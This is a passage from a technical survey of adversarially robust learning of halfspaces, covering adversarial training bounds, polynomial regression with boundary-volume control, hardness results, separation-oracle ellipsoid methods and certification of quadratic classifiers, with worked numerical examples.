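Under a Gaussian, the band has the same mass for every w. OPT₀, the lowest ordinary error of any halfspace, is at most OPT_γ, and so is the band mass. A proper learner with ordinary error OPT₀ + ε therefore has robust risk at most 2·OPT_γ + ε, even if it ignores the adversary. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* cites a polynomial-time proper learner from 2021 that nearly achieves this ordinary error for Gaussian inputs, reaching (1 + α)·OPT₀ + ε for any constant α > 0. If OPT₀ = 5%, γ = 0.1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that learner's robust risk is at most 14.5%, while OPT_γ is between 8% and 13%.

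For ℓ∞ shifts, the band is |w·x| ≤ γ‖w‖₁, and the share of points in it varies with w. Suppose the best halfspace uses only the first of 784 coordinates. Tilting w by 1.8 degrees towards a direction spread evenly over the others changes the label of only 1% of points but raises ‖w‖₁ from 1 to 1.88. At γ = 0.05, this increases the share of points in the band from 4.0% to 7.5%, which ordinary learning does not penalize.

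### Adversarial training with a convex loss

Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, study adversarial training in this setting. They assume that the projection of the inputs onto any plane through the origin has density at most a constant everywhere and at least a constant near the origin. The upper bound keeps points from crowding around a hyperplane. The lower bound makes OPT_γ at least of order γ, because the band always has mass of at least that order.

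For the logistic loss, their bound on the robust risk is Õ(√OPT_γ) for ℓ2 shifts. The proof compares the learner's loss with that of the best halfspace u, scaled to weights c·u. A point with margin m under u then has worst-case loss ln(1 + exp(−c(m − γ))). For ℓ2 shifts and Gaussian inputs, the points fall into three groups:

1. **Margin at most γ.** These are a fraction OPT_γ of all points, and each has a loss of at most ln 2 + c(γ − m).
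2. **Margin between γ and γ + β.** These are at most a fraction 0.8β, and each has a loss of at most ln 2.
3. **Larger margins.** Each of these has a loss of at most exp(−cβ).

Setting β = √OPT_γ and c = ln(1/OPT_γ)/β makes the total of order √OPT_γ, up to logarithmic factors. The minimiser's loss is no higher than that of c·u, and each of its robust errors incurs a loss of at least ln 2, so its robust risk is of the same order.

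In the last section, a few distant mislabeled points caused hinge loss minimization to produce a bad classifier. Such points do less harm here because a Gaussian has few distant points, but the bound is still weak. When OPT_γ = 1%, √OPT_γ is 10%, and the logarithmic factor of 4.6 raises this to 46%.

The printed result also requires every input to have ℓp norm at most 1. For ℓ2 this contradicts the density assumption in high dimensions. If vectors have length at most 1, the average of their coordinates' mean squares is at most 1/d, so the density on some plane must reach at least d/(4π), which is about 62 for d = 784. The proof above still works for Gaussian inputs, because their tails add only another logarithmic factor to the first group. For ℓ∞, the uniform distribution on the cube satisfies both the norm bound and the density assumption.

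For ℓ∞ shifts, the bound becomes

Õ(d^(1/4)·√OPT_γ + d^(1/2)·OPT_γ).

The bound depends on the dimension because a w with ‖w‖₁ = 1 can have Euclidean length as small as 1/√d. Its scores are then so small that the second group can contain a fraction √d·β of the points. The term d^(1/2)·OPT_γ is the square of the other term, so it is the larger of the two only when the bound exceeds 100%. With 784 coordinates and OPT_γ = 0.1%, the larger term is 17% and the smaller is 3%, ignoring constants and logarithms. With OPT_γ = 1%, they are 53% and 28%.

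### A loss that levels off

To improve these bounds, Zou and colleagues replace the convex loss with

φ(z) = exp(−z/γ) if z > 0, and 2 − exp(z/γ) if z ≤ 0,

where z is the margin minus γ. No point can cost more than 2, however far it lies on the wrong side. The algorithm takes one gradient step per example and then moves w back to ‖w‖\* = 1.

The input assumption keeps gradient descent from getting stuck where this loss is flat. The slope is about 1/γ near the current hyperplane and fades within a few multiples of γ. A fraction of order γ of the points lies in that region, so their total pull is of constant size. If the angle between w and the best halfspace is well above γ, nearly all correctly labelled points in the region pull w towards the best halfspace. Wrongly labelled points can pull it back with a total strength of at most about their share divided by γ. As long as that share is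 below a small multiple of γ, the angle shrinks until it is of order γ. At that point, the fraction of points on which w and the best halfspace disagree, the mass of the band, and OPT_γ are all of order γ, so the robust risk is O(OPT_γ).

The share of wrong labels is thus a real restriction, although the abstract of the paper leaves it out. The results compare as follows:

| Loss | ℓ2 shifts | ℓ∞ shifts |
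|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Õ(√OPT_γ) | Õ(d^(1/4)·√OPT_γ + d^(1/2)·OPT_γ) |
| Sigmoidal | O(OPT_γ) | O(d^(1/4)·‖u‖₂^(1/2)·OPT_γ) |
| Conditions for the sigmoidal bound | ordinary error of u at most order γ; γ at most a constant | ordinary error of u at most order γ/d; γ at most order d^(−3/4) |

Here u is the weight vector of the most robust halfspace, scaled to dual norm 1. For ℓ∞ shifts, ‖u‖₂ lies between 1/√d and 1 (the paper's lower limit has a sign error in the exponent). The dimension cancels and the bound is O(OPT_γ) if u spreads its weight evenly, but the bound has an extra factor of d^(1/4), or 5.3 for d = 784, if u puts all its weight on one coordinate.

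The conditions for ℓ∞ shifts are very strict. With 784 coordinates and constants ignored, γ can be at most 0.0067 and u can mislabel at most about one point in 100,000, which is close to assuming clean labels. For ℓ2 shifts, the theorem allows many more wrong labels, but it still does not cover a case such as γ = 0.001 with 5% of labels wrong.

For ℓ2, the number of steps is of order d/γ⁴ at a fixed failure probability, or about 8 million for d = 784 and γ = 0.1. The theorem guarantees only that one of the iterates is good, so the learner again needs held-out data to pick it. An ordinary proper learner already achieves 2·OPT_γ + ε or close to it for Gaussian inputs, so the ℓ2 result is mainly interesting as an explanation of why adversarial training works.

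### Polynomial regression and its fragile output

None of these bounds guarantees an error within ε of the best halfspace's. The standard way to reach ordinary error OPT₀ + ε is polynomial regression. If the input distribution is log-concave and sub-Gaussian (its tails fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's), some polynomial of degree Õ(1/ε²) differs from the best halfspace by O(ε) on average. The learner finds the polynomial p of that degree with the smallest average |p(x) − y| by solving a convex problem in d^Õ(1/ε²) coefficients.

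The algorithm then picks a threshold t between −1 and 1 and outputs the classifier sign(p(x) − t). If t is drawn uniformly, the classifier is wrong at x only when t falls between p(x) and y, which happens with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2. For the best halfspace h, the average of |h(x) − y|/2 is exactly OPT₀, so the classifier's expected error is at most OPT₀ + O(ε).

The sign of a polynomial can be fragile almost everywhere, like the product of a hundred coordinates at the beginning. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* measures this by the boundary volume

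Pr[some z with ‖z‖₂ ≤ γ has h(x + z) ≠ h(x)].

This definition does not involve labels. For a halfspace, the boundary volume is the mass of the band. The paper's algorithm outputs a classifier with error OPT₀ + O(ε) and boundary volume O(γ + ε), and still runs in time d^Õ(1/ε²). (The informal statement of the theorem gives a boundary volume of O(γ), but the proof gives O(γ + ε).) The algorithm adds three steps to polynomial regression.

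#### Limiting the effect of random noise

Checking a polynomial at every allowed shift of the input is hard, so the algorithm instead limits how often random noise changes the label. Let φ(x) be the probability that adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10γ to every coordinate of x changes the label. For a halfspace and Gaussian inputs, φ averages arctan(10γ)/π, or about 3.2γ. It never exceeds ½, because the noise is at least as likely to move a point away from the hyperplane as towards it.

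The regression therefore has two extra constraints. The polynomial may change by at most 100γ + ε on average under this noise (after halving, so that a changed label counts as 1), and almost no point may have a change far above ½. Both constraints are convex in the coefficients. The polynomial that approximates the best halfspace satisfies them, so adding them barely reduces accuracy.

#### Combining four thresholds

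In expectation, a random threshold t gives a low error, a low average φ and few points with high φ, but a single t may not achieve all three at once. The algorithm therefore draws about 100/ε² thresholds. With high probability, all three quantities are low when averaged over these thresholds. Each threshold corresponds to a point in three dimensions whose coordinates are the three quantities. By Carathéodory's theorem, the average of these points is also a weighted average of at most four of them, and a linear program finds suitable weights.

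The algorithm combines the four thresholds into one classifier by cutting the space into four slabs perpendicular to a random direction. Each slab uses one threshold and has probability equal to that threshold's weight. In high dimensions, almost any large set of points has a roughly Gaussian distribution along a random direction, so each slab contains a share of the errors roughly proportional to its probability. The three cuts add at most 6γ to the boundary volume. Using all 100/ε² thresholds would require far more cuts, and too many points would lie near a cut.

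#### Correcting isolated points

The last step turns robustness to random noise into robustness to an adversary. For each x, the algorithm estimates φ(x) from noisy copies of x and flips the label if the estimate is above 0.8.

Suppose φ(x) is at most 0.1, and let x′ be a point within γ of x. The noisy copies of x and x′ follow Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 10γ and centres at most γ apart, so the probability of any event differs by at most 0.05 between them. At most 15% of the copies of x′ therefore have a different label from x. If x′ has the same label as x, then φ(x′) is at most 0.15, and the algorithm keeps the label. If x′ has the opposite label, then φ(x′) is at least 0.85, and the algorithm flips it. Either way, the two points end up with the same label.

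Only points with φ(x) above 0.1 can remain fragile, and by Markov's inequality their share is at most ten times the average of φ. The proof bounds this average by 200γ + O(ε), so the boundary volume is at most about 2,000γ + O(ε). The printed proof has 0.9 instead of 0.1 here, which makes the constant look nine times smaller. The bound is useful only for very small γ. For comparison, a halfspace has a boundary volume of 0.8γ.

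The theorem also requires ε ≥ d^(−1/7), because the slabs need a high dimension. For ε = 0.1, d must be at least ten million. Even at d = 784, d^(1/ε²) would be about 10²⁸⁹, so nobody could run the algorithm at this accuracy. The algorithm does show that robustness does not change how the running time grows.

For Gaussian inputs, the 2026 proper learner from the end of the last section is nearly as fast and needs no correction, since it returns a halfspace. The improper algorithm matters more for other log-concave inputs, for which, according to the 2025 paper, no proper learner with running time 2^o(d) was known.

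### Low boundary volume and the best robust halfspace

The robust risk of any classifier is at most its error plus its boundary volume. The 2025 algorithm therefore has robust risk at most OPT₀ + O(γ + ε), which is at most OPT_γ + O(γ + ε) because OPT₀ ≤ OPT_γ. The goal in the last section was OPT_γ + ε, so this bound has an extra term of order γ, which does not shrink with ε when γ is fixed.

The halfspace with the fewest ordinary errors may also not be the most robust one. For example, let γ = 0.5 and let x be a single Gaussian input whose label is always its sign. A threshold at 0 makes no ordinary errors, but the adversary can cause an error on the 38.3% of points between −0.5 and 0.5. A threshold at 0.5 mislabels 19.1% of points, but its robust errors are only the 34.1% of points between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.1, thresholds at 0 and 0.1 have almost equal robust risks, 7.97% and 7.93%.

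### Hardness under Gaussian inputs

Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, show that polynomial-time learners cannot reach OPT₀ + ε for every ε, even when the inputs are exactly Gaussian and b = 0. They assume that no algorithm solves the Learning With Errors problem from cryptography in time 2^(d^c) for any c < 1. In this problem, an algorithm receives random integer vectors, each paired with a number, and must decide whether the numbers are purely random or whether each is the inner product of its vector with one fixed secret vector, plus a small error, modulo some q.

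The proof starts from a version of the problem with Gaussian vectors and converts the numbers into labels of +1 and −1. If the numbers are random, the labels are coin flips and every halfspace has an error of 50%. Otherwise the halfspace whose weights are the secret vector does noticeably better. A learner that gets close enough to the best halfspace would therefore solve the cryptographic problem. It follows that for any c > 0, no polynomial-time learner guarantees an error of

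OPT₀ + 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c).

This bound falls very slowly, and 1/√(ln d) is still 0.27 when d is one million. For any fixed ε, polynomial regression takes polynomial time in d, so the theorem only limits how fast ε can shrink as d grows. Huang and Juba note that a gap remains, because the best known algorithms need more than polynomial time for an ε of order 1/√(log d). A 2023 result had already given the same barrier for halfspaces with an offset, but its proof used two parallel hyperplanes, so it did not cover b = 0.

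The theorem concerns ordinary error, but part of it carries over to ℓ2 shifts. A learner with robust risk at most OPT_γ + ε/2 has ordinary error at most OPT₀ + 0.8γ + ε/2, which is below OPT₀ + ε if γ ≤ 0.6ε. Robust learning at such small radii is therefore just as hard as ordinary learning. This holds even with a relaxed radius, since robust risk at any radius is at least the ordinary error. The argument does not show hardness at a fixed radius such as 0.1.

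The theorem does not rule out guarantees with an error factor, such as (1 + α)·OPT₀ + ε with a fixed ε, and it does not cover random or bounded label errors. The proof requires only that the secret halfspace beat random guessing by a little more than ε, so OPT₀ can be close to 50% in its hard cases, unlike in a data set with 5% wrong labels. Under Gaussian inputs, the same barrier applies to two related tasks: finding a halfspace whose positive side contains almost only positive points, and finding the halfspace-shaped subgroup that a decision rule treats most unequally.

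Other lower bounds apply only to certain types of algorithm. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* cites one for statistical query algorithms, which matches d^Õ(1/ε²) up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Huang and Juba cite a 2020 result that, under Gaussian inputs, minimising any convex loss that depends monotonically on the score cannot guarantee an error below order OPT₀·√(log(1/OPT₀)). At OPT₀ = 1% this is about 2%, compared with the 10% from √OPT, so adversarial training with the logistic loss may do better than its proven bound.

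### Checking the assumptions on real data

A finite sample can't prove that inputs are log-concave, because the assumption concerns every direction in d dimensions, but it can easily rule this out. For example, if a pixel is exactly 0 on 80% of images, then 80% of points lie on a single hyperplane, and no bound of order γ can hold there.

Rescaling does not remove such a spike. It can give every direction variance 1, as isotropy requires, but it also changes the adversary's ball. In a direction where the data have standard deviation 0.01, a shift of 0.001 becomes a shift of 0.1. The γ in the theorem is the radius after rescaling.

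A learner may not need the full assumption about the inputs. For ordinary error and Gaussian inputs, Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari showed in 2023 that it is enough to check whether the sample averages of low-degree products of the coordinates are close to their Gaussian values. If the sample passes, the learner's error is at most OPT₀ + ε with high probability, whatever the true distribution. The check takes about as long as polynomial regression.

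Once a halfspace has been learned, the held-out test from the section on sample sizes works for any input distribution, and the user can measure the mass of the band even with unlabelled data. If the inputs turn out not to be log-concave, the measured robust risk is still valid, and the user loses only the guarantee that no other halfspace is much better.

Users can also check the robustness of the 2025 algorithm's more complicated output, even if they don't trust whoever trained it. In general, as the paper recounts, a dishonest trainer can hide fragile points so well that no efficient test finds them. Here the user first checks that the classifier has the prescribed form, with one polynomial, four thresholds and three cuts. Then a point x is certainly robust if φ(x) is at most 0.1 and x lies more than γ from every cut. The argument about overlapping clouds holds for any input distribution,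 so log-concavity is needed only to show that most points pass this test.

Estimating φ(x) without any chance of error requires the unproven assumption that randomness never makes algorithms more than polynomially faster. Without that assumption, users can build the classifier themselves from the trainer's parameters and their own random noise, with a small probability of failure. The check does not cover accuracy, which users have to measure on their own labelled data.

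## Other convex perturbation sets: when a separation oracle is enough

For a norm ball, the dual norm of w describes everything the adversary can do to a halfspace. Many realistic perturbation sets have no such formula. An adversary might rotate an image by a few degrees, brighten pixels but never darken them, or choose between two kinds of attack. With clean labels, a learner can often still find a robust halfspace in polynomial time if it can quickly search U(x), the set of allowed perturbations of x.

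Below, U(x) is bounded, and b = 0 unless stated otherwise. To allow an offset, the learner appends a coordinate equal to 1 to every point of U(x).

### Only the convex hull matters

Even if U(x) has holes, gaps or curved edges, a halfspace is correct on all of U(x) exactly when it is correct on all of its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its points. If y(w·z) is positive at several points z, it is also positive at any weighted average of them, so being correct on U(x) implies being correct on the hull. The converse holds because the hull contains U(x). Montasser and colleagues therefore consider only convex sets.

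For example, suppose the adversary can change any one coordinate by up to γ. In the plane, U(x) is a cross, and its convex hull is the diamond with the same four tips, which is the ℓ1 ball of radius γ around x. A halfspace is robust to this adversary exactly when it is robust to every ℓ1 shift of size at most γ, so the linear program for ℓ1 shifts solves the problem. This equivalence can fail for a classifier with a curved boundary, which could give the gaps between the arms of the cross a different label.

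### Oracles and certification

There are three ways in which a learner might have access to U(x):

- A membership oracle reports whether a given point z lies in U(x).
- A separation oracle does the same, but if z lies outside, it also returns a non-zero vector c with c·z′ ≤ c·z for every z′ in U(x). The hyperplane through z perpendicular to c then has all of U(x) on one side.
- A robust certification procedure takes a halfspace and a labelled example (x, y). It either confirms that the halfspace is correct on all of U(x) or returns a point of U(x) that the halfspace misclassifies.

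A separation oracle is often easy to write. If linear inequalities define U(x), the oracle checks a point z against each one and returns one that z violates, as *Hesse's Redemption* (2025) describes. If U(x) is a Euclidean ball around x, the vector c = z − x separates any point z outside the ball from it.

The ellipsoid method finds a point in a convex set K using only a separation oracle. It starts with a ball of radius R that contains K and queries the centre. If the centre is not in K, the oracle's hyperplane rules out half of the ball. The method encloses the other half in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, queries the new centre, and repeats. *Convex Optimization* (2014) shows that, in n dimensions, each cut shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2n)). If K contains a ball of radius r, the method therefore finds a point of K within about 2n² ln(R/r) cuts. Shor and, independently,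 Yudin and Nemirovski developed the method in the 1970s. Khachiyan used it in 1979 to prove the first polynomial time bound for linear programming, according to *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (2026).

### From a separation oracle to a robust halfspace

Let L be the number of bits needed to write down the training examples, their perturbations and the robust weight vectors. Montasser and colleagues prove that if some halfspace is robustly correct on all m training examples, and the separation oracle for U runs in time polynomial in d and L, then a learner can find such a halfspace in time polynomial in m, d and L. The learner does this by running one ellipsoid search inside another.

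The outer search looks for a weight vector. The robustly correct weight vectors form a convex set, as in the clean-label case for norm balls. At each centre w, the learner certifies w on every training example. If w passes everywhere, the search is over. Otherwise, certification returns a point z in some U(x) with y(w·z) ≤ 0. Every robustly correct v has y(v·z) > 0, so

yz·(v − w) > 0.

The learner uses the misclassified point to make the cut, discarding all weight vectors on the wrong side of the hyperplane that passes through w and is perpendicular to z.

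The inner search certifies w on one example by looking for a point that lies in U(x) and also on the wrong side of w. Both conditions define convex sets, so their intersection is convex too. At each centre z there are three cases:

1. If z lies outside U(x), the separation oracle returns a cut.
2. If z lies in U(x) but w labels it correctly, then y(w·z) is positive. It is zero or negative at every misclassified point, so yw gives the cut.
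3. If z lies in U(x) and w mislabels it, the inner search returns z to the outer one.

If the inner search finds nothing, w passes on this example.

#### Three cuts on a triangle

Take a single example x = (2, 0) with label +1, and let U(x) be the triangle with corners (4, 0), (4, −3) and (−1, 2). The outer search starts with the unit disc of weight vectors. To keep the numbers simple, suppose certification returns x itself at w = (0, 0), where every point has score 0, and the worst corner at every other w.

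| Centre w | Misclassified point | Its score | Next centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | (0.333, 0) |
| (0.333, 0) | (−1, 2) | −0.333 | (0.272, 0.370) |
| (0.272, 0.370) | (4, −3) | −0.023 | (0.445, 0.236) |

At the last centre, w = (0.445, 0.236), the corners have scores 1.78, 1.07 and 0.03, so w is correct on the whole triangle. Each cut left an ellipse with 77% of the previous area. The robustly correct weight vectors fill 7.4% of the disc, so the search could take at most nine cuts.

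For the second row, the inner search looks for a point of the triangle whose first coordinate is at most 0. It starts from a circle of radius √13 around x = (2, 0), which contains the whole triangle. This centre lies in the triangle, but w labels it correctly, so the first cut comes from w. The next centre is (0.80, 0). The coordinates of every point in the triangle sum to at least 1, so this centre lies outside, and the oracle returns the edge where the sum equals 1 as the second cut. The misclassified part of the triangle has an area of 0.3, and the search reaches it after at most 18 cuts.

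#### The cost, and where the bit length comes in

The ratio R/r can be as large as an exponential in L, so ln(R/r) is of order L. Each ellipsoid search then takes order d²L queries. The outer search may have to certify all m examples at every step, and each certification is an inner search of its own. The total is order

m · d²L · d²L = m·d⁴L²

calls to the separation oracle. For 10,000 images with 784 pixels and L = 50, this is about 10¹⁹ calls, ignoring constants, so nobody would run the algorithm in this form. *Convex Optimization* notes that practitioners almost never use the ellipsoid method, because the volume falls at about the guaranteed rate even on easy problems. Vaidya's cutting-plane method needs only order n·ln(nR/r) queries, which reduces the count to about 10¹³, ignoring logarithmic factors. If a formula gives the worst point of U(x), as it does for norm balls, the inner search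 disappears and about 4 × 10⁸ evaluations of the formula are enough.

To see why L matters, suppose a one-dimensional classifier with an offset must separate a point at 1 with label +1 from a point at 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ with label −1. The threshold must lie in an interval of length 2⁻⁵⁰, and binary search takes about 50 steps to reach it. Even without an adversary, removing the dependence on L would require a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, whose number of arithmetic steps is at most a polynomial in m and d alone. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, restates the theorem and still lists finding such an algorithm as an open problem.

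#### When the misclassified part is very thin

The proof relies on the ellipsoid method to report that a set is empty, but the final ellipsoid proves only that the set has small volume, as *Vanishing Ideals and the Computational Tractability of Sum-of-Squares over Boolean Domains* (2026) points out. The misclassified part of U(x) may be a single corner that just touches the hyperplane. The inner search would almost certainly miss this corner and wrongly certify w. *Randomized k-server in polynomial time* (2026) notes that a full-dimensional polytope cannot be missed this way, because its volume has a lower bound that is exponentially small in its encoding length, but a single corner is not full-dimensional.

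The inner search can avoid this problem by accepting points with a score y(w·z) of at most τ, for some small τ > 0, instead of at most 0. Suppose that w and every point of U(x) have Euclidean length at most 1, and that U(x) contains a ball of radius r. If U(x) contains a misclassified point z₀, then scaling U(x) by τ/2 towards z₀ gives a copy that contains a ball of radius rτ/2. Every point of this copy lies within τ of z₀ and so has a score of at most τ. The inner search therefore finds an acceptable point within about 2d² ln(2/(rτ)) cuts, or 15d² cuts for r = 0.1 and τ = 0.01. If it finds none, every point of U(x) has a positive score.

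The outer search then discards only weight vectors that give some perturbed point a score of τ or less. If a unit vector gives every perturbed training point a score of at least s, the learner can set τ = s/2. The outer search then never discards any of the ball of radius s/4 around a slightly shortened copy of that vector, so it needs at most about 2d² ln(4/s) steps. A learner that doesn't know s can start with a large τ and halve it until the search succeeds.

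If U(x) is flat, it contains no ball, so the learner must search within the lower-dimensional subspace that contains it. For a polyhedron, *Hesse's Redemption* gives an algorithm that finds this subspace using the separation oracle.

### Which perturbation sets qualify

The theorem allows U(x) to have a different shape at every x. For example, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the adversary can only choose points in the part of the ℓ∞ ball that lies inside the unit cube. The shape of this part differs between dark and bright images. A separation oracle for an intersection can query the oracle of each set in turn.

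If an adversary can choose one of several types of attack, its perturbation set is the union of the sets for each type. A halfspace is correct on the union exactly when it is correct on each part, so the learner can certify the parts one at a time and doesn't need an oracle for the convex hull of the union. For example, the halfspace 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 again has score 8 at the point (3, 1). An ℓ∞ shift of 0.5 lowers the score by at most 3.5, and an ℓ1 shift of 1.5 lowers it by at most 6. The score therefore stays at 2 or above if the adversary must choose one shift, but applying both can lower it by 9.5, to −1.5, and the classifier fails.

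Montasser and colleagues also mention translations and rotations of images. If the adversary can choose only from a finite list, such as all rotations from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of one degree, certification takes 61 dot products per image. A continuous range of angles traces a curve in pixel space, and the learner needs a separation oracle for the convex hull of that curve.

#### Feature maps

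The theorem extends to classifiers that are linear after a fixed feature map φ, which output the sign of w·φ(x) on input x. The adversary still moves x within U(x), so the possible feature vectors form the set φ(U(x)). This set is usually not convex, but again only its convex hull matters. The learner needs a separation oracle for that hull, or any other way to find misclassified points.

With one input and φ(x) = (x, x²), for instance, a halfspace can label an interval +1 and everything outside it −1. For x = 2 and γ = 1, the image of the ball is an arc of a parabola from (1, 1) to (3, 9). Its hull lies between the arc and the straight line joining the two ends. The oracle therefore checks two things about a point (z₁, z₂):

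- If z₂ is below z₁², the tangent to the parabola at z₁ separates the point from the hull.
- If z₂ is above 4z₁ − 3, the line through the two ends does.

### When success on the training set carries over to new data

The algorithm returns a halfspace with no robust errors on the training set whenever the perturbation sets are convex and have a separation oracle. Montasser and colleagues prove a learning guarantee only for U(x) = x + B, where B is a non-empty, closed, convex set that is symmetric around the origin and is the same for every x. They need this restriction because their sample bound uses Cullina and colleagues' result that the adversarial VC dimension stays at d + 1 for such sets.

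Symmetry turns out to be unnecessary if the halfspaces have an offset. For a bounded set B, let mid be the average of the smallest and largest values of w·δ over B, and let h be half the difference between them. The adversary can lower w·x by h − mid for a positive example and raise it by h + mid for a negative one. The halfspace is thus robustly correct exactly when

y(w·x + b + mid) > h,

apart from ties. The term mid only changes the offset, and h takes the place of γ‖w‖\*, so the earlier proof again gives d + 1.

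Sets that vary with x can need more data:

| Perturbation set | Adversarial VC dimension |
|---|---|
| U(x) = x + B for one bounded set B | at most d + 1 |
| Norm balls whose radius γ(x) depends on x | at most d + 2 |
| k possible transformations of x | order d·log k |
| Arbitrary convex sets | can be infinite, even in the plane |

In the second row, the condition y(w·x + b) − γ(x)‖w‖\* > 0 is linear in w, b and ‖w‖\*, which are d + 2 numbers in total. In the third row, a halfspace's robust errors on m examples depend only on the labels it gives the km transformed points, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of such labellings. For 784 pixels and 61 rotations, the dimension is at most about 8,500, compared with 785 without an adversary.

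The last row follows from this construction. Take n points near the centre of a large circle, all with label +1, and choose a different spot on the circle for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of these points. Let U(xᵢ) be the convex hull of xᵢ and the spots of all subsets containing xᵢ. A line that cuts off only one subset's spot, and labels it −1, makes a robust error on exactly the points in that subset. Halfspaces can therefore produce every error pattern on n points, for any n. With n = 20, a learner that has seen ten of the points may return the line that fails on the other ten. That line has zero robust error on the training set but 50% on new data if all 20 points are equally likely.

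An improper learner can avoid this. If three lines cut off three different spots, no two of them err at the same point, so their majority vote is correct on every U(xᵢ). Montasser's 2026 bagging method takes such votes over halfspaces trained on different parts of the data, and it works for any perturbation sets when the labels are clean. Each training run needs a halfspace with no robust errors on its part of the data, and the nested ellipsoid search finds one. Together, the two results give an efficient robust learner for any convex sets with a separation oracle, although its output is not a halfspace.

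### Evaluating the robust loss already yields an oracle

Montasser and colleagues partly answer the question of how much weaker the learner's access to U(x) could be. Suppose a fast procedure can determine whether any given halfspace with an offset makes a robust error on (x, y). Then for any tolerance τ > 0, there is an approximate separation oracle for U(x). Given a point z, the oracle either reports that z lies within distance τ of U(x) or returns a hyperplane separating z from U(x). The oracle runs in time polynomial in d, L, log(1/τ) and log R, where R ≥ 1 bounds the length of the points in U(x).

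In one dimension, let U(x) be the interval from 2 to 5, which is unknown to the learner. To test whether z = 1 lies in U(x), the learner checks whether the halfspace z − 1.5 is robustly correct for the label +1. It is, and it gives z = 1 a negative score, so the threshold 1.5 separates z = 1 from U(x). The point z = 3 lies in U(x), so no halfspace is positive on the whole interval and negative at z = 3.

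The proof automates this search:

1. Let K be the set of all pairs (w, b) that label every point of U(x) +1. K is convex, and one evaluation of the robust loss shows whether a pair belongs to it. The procedure is therefore a membership oracle for K.
2. A 2018 result of Lee and colleagues turns a membership oracle for a convex set into an approximate separation oracle, with order dL·log(d/η) queries for accuracy η. The conversion needs a known ball inside the set. The printed proof doesn't mention one, but a small ball around w = 0, b = 1 always lies in K.
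3. To handle a query z, run the ellipsoid method on the pairs in K that also satisfy w·z + b ≤ −τ/2.
4. If the search finds a pair, its accuracy of η = τ/(4R) guarantees that w·z′ + b > −τ/2 for every z′ in U(x). Hence w·z′ > w·z, and −w is the separating vector. (The printed proof returns w, which has the wrong sign for its own definition.)
5. If the search finds nothing, z lies within τ of U(x). Otherwise, let w be the unit vector that points from z to the nearest point of U(x), and choose b so that z has score −3τ/4. Every point of U(x) then has a score above τ/4. Small changes to w and b preserve both properties, so the search would have had a whole ball of suitable pairs to find.

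This argument fails without the offset, because a halfspace through the origin contains U(x) exactly when it contains 2U(x), the copy that is twice as large and twice as far from the origin.

Grötschel and colleagues proved in 1981 that separating points from a convex set and optimising a linear function over it are equivalent up to polynomial factors. Both theorems are instances of this result, because finding the worst point of U(x) for a given w means optimising a linear function over U(x).

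The converse concerns a procedure that evaluates the robust loss of every halfspace. A learner needs to find only one good halfspace, so the converse does not show that learning requires a separation oracle. Suppose U(x) is a subset of an ℓ∞ ball and is hard to search. If some halfspace correctly classifies every point in the ball around each training example, the learner can find one by solving the linear program for the ball, without examining U(x). This approach fails only when the data are robustly separable against U(x) but not against the ball, and the theorem does not settle whether another method could succeed in that case.

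### Quadratic classifiers under ℓ∞ shifts

Certification can be intractable even when the feature map is simple. A quadratic classifier outputs the sign of a degree-2 polynomial p(x). If φ(x) lists all coordinates and all products of two coordinates, p is a linear function of φ(x) plus an offset. An image with 784 pixels has 308,504 such features. Without an adversary, linear programming finds a classifier consistent with clean labels in polynomial time.

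Certifying such a classifier against ℓ∞ shifts requires maximising a quadratic polynomial over a cube. This is NP-hard, because the earlier Max-Cut example for ReLU networks also works with (xᵢ − xⱼ)² in place of |xᵢ − xⱼ|. A polynomial-time separation oracle for the hull of φ(U(x)) would allow certification in polynomial time, so no such oracle exists unless P = NP.

#### Trading radius for speed

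Awasthi and colleagues show how to certify approximately. Their procedure either finds a misclassified point within radius C√(log n)·γ, where n is the number of coordinates and C is a constant, or proves that there is none within radius γ. It works in three steps:

1. Replace each coordinate of the shift with a vector of length at most γ, and each product of two coordinates with an inner product. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that computers can solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy. Its maximum is at least as high as the true one, so if the adversary cannot succeed even here, the point is certified.
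2. Otherwise, project all the vectors onto a random Gaussian direction, except for the part of each vector that represents its fixed value. This gives one number per coordinate, and the polynomial's average value at these random shifts equals the maximum of the semidefinite program.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best shift. With high probability, no coordinate exceeds order √(log n)·γ.

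Using this procedure, an ellipsoid search over the coefficients of p finds a quadratic classifier that is robust on the training set at radius γ/O(√(log n)), if some quadratic classifier is robust at radius γ. For n = 784, √(ln n) is about 2.6, not counting the constant hidden in the O-notation.

Their guarantee for new data has a gap. They apply the sample bound for halfspaces by treating the quadratic classifier as linear in φ(x), but that bound requires perturbation sets of the form x + B, with the same B for every x. The image of a ball under φ changes shape with x. For one-dimensional x and γ = 1, x² ranges from 0 to 1 around x = 0, but from 81 to 121 around x = 10. The result for the training set does not depend on this step.

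#### The hardness theorem

Awasthi and colleagues also prove that some loss of radius is hard to avoid. They start from quadratic programming, the problem of maximising a sum of terms aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ in which every xᵢ is +1 or −1. Let q be a factor such that it is NP-hard to distinguish a maximum below s from one above qs. The theorem assumes NP ≠ RP, which means that not every NP problem has a fast randomised algorithm of a certain type. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can take order n² labelled points and distinguish between two cases:

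- Some quadratic classifier is robustly correct on all the points at ℓ∞ radius γ.
- No quadratic classifier is robustly correct on all of them even at a smaller radius, of order γ/√q.

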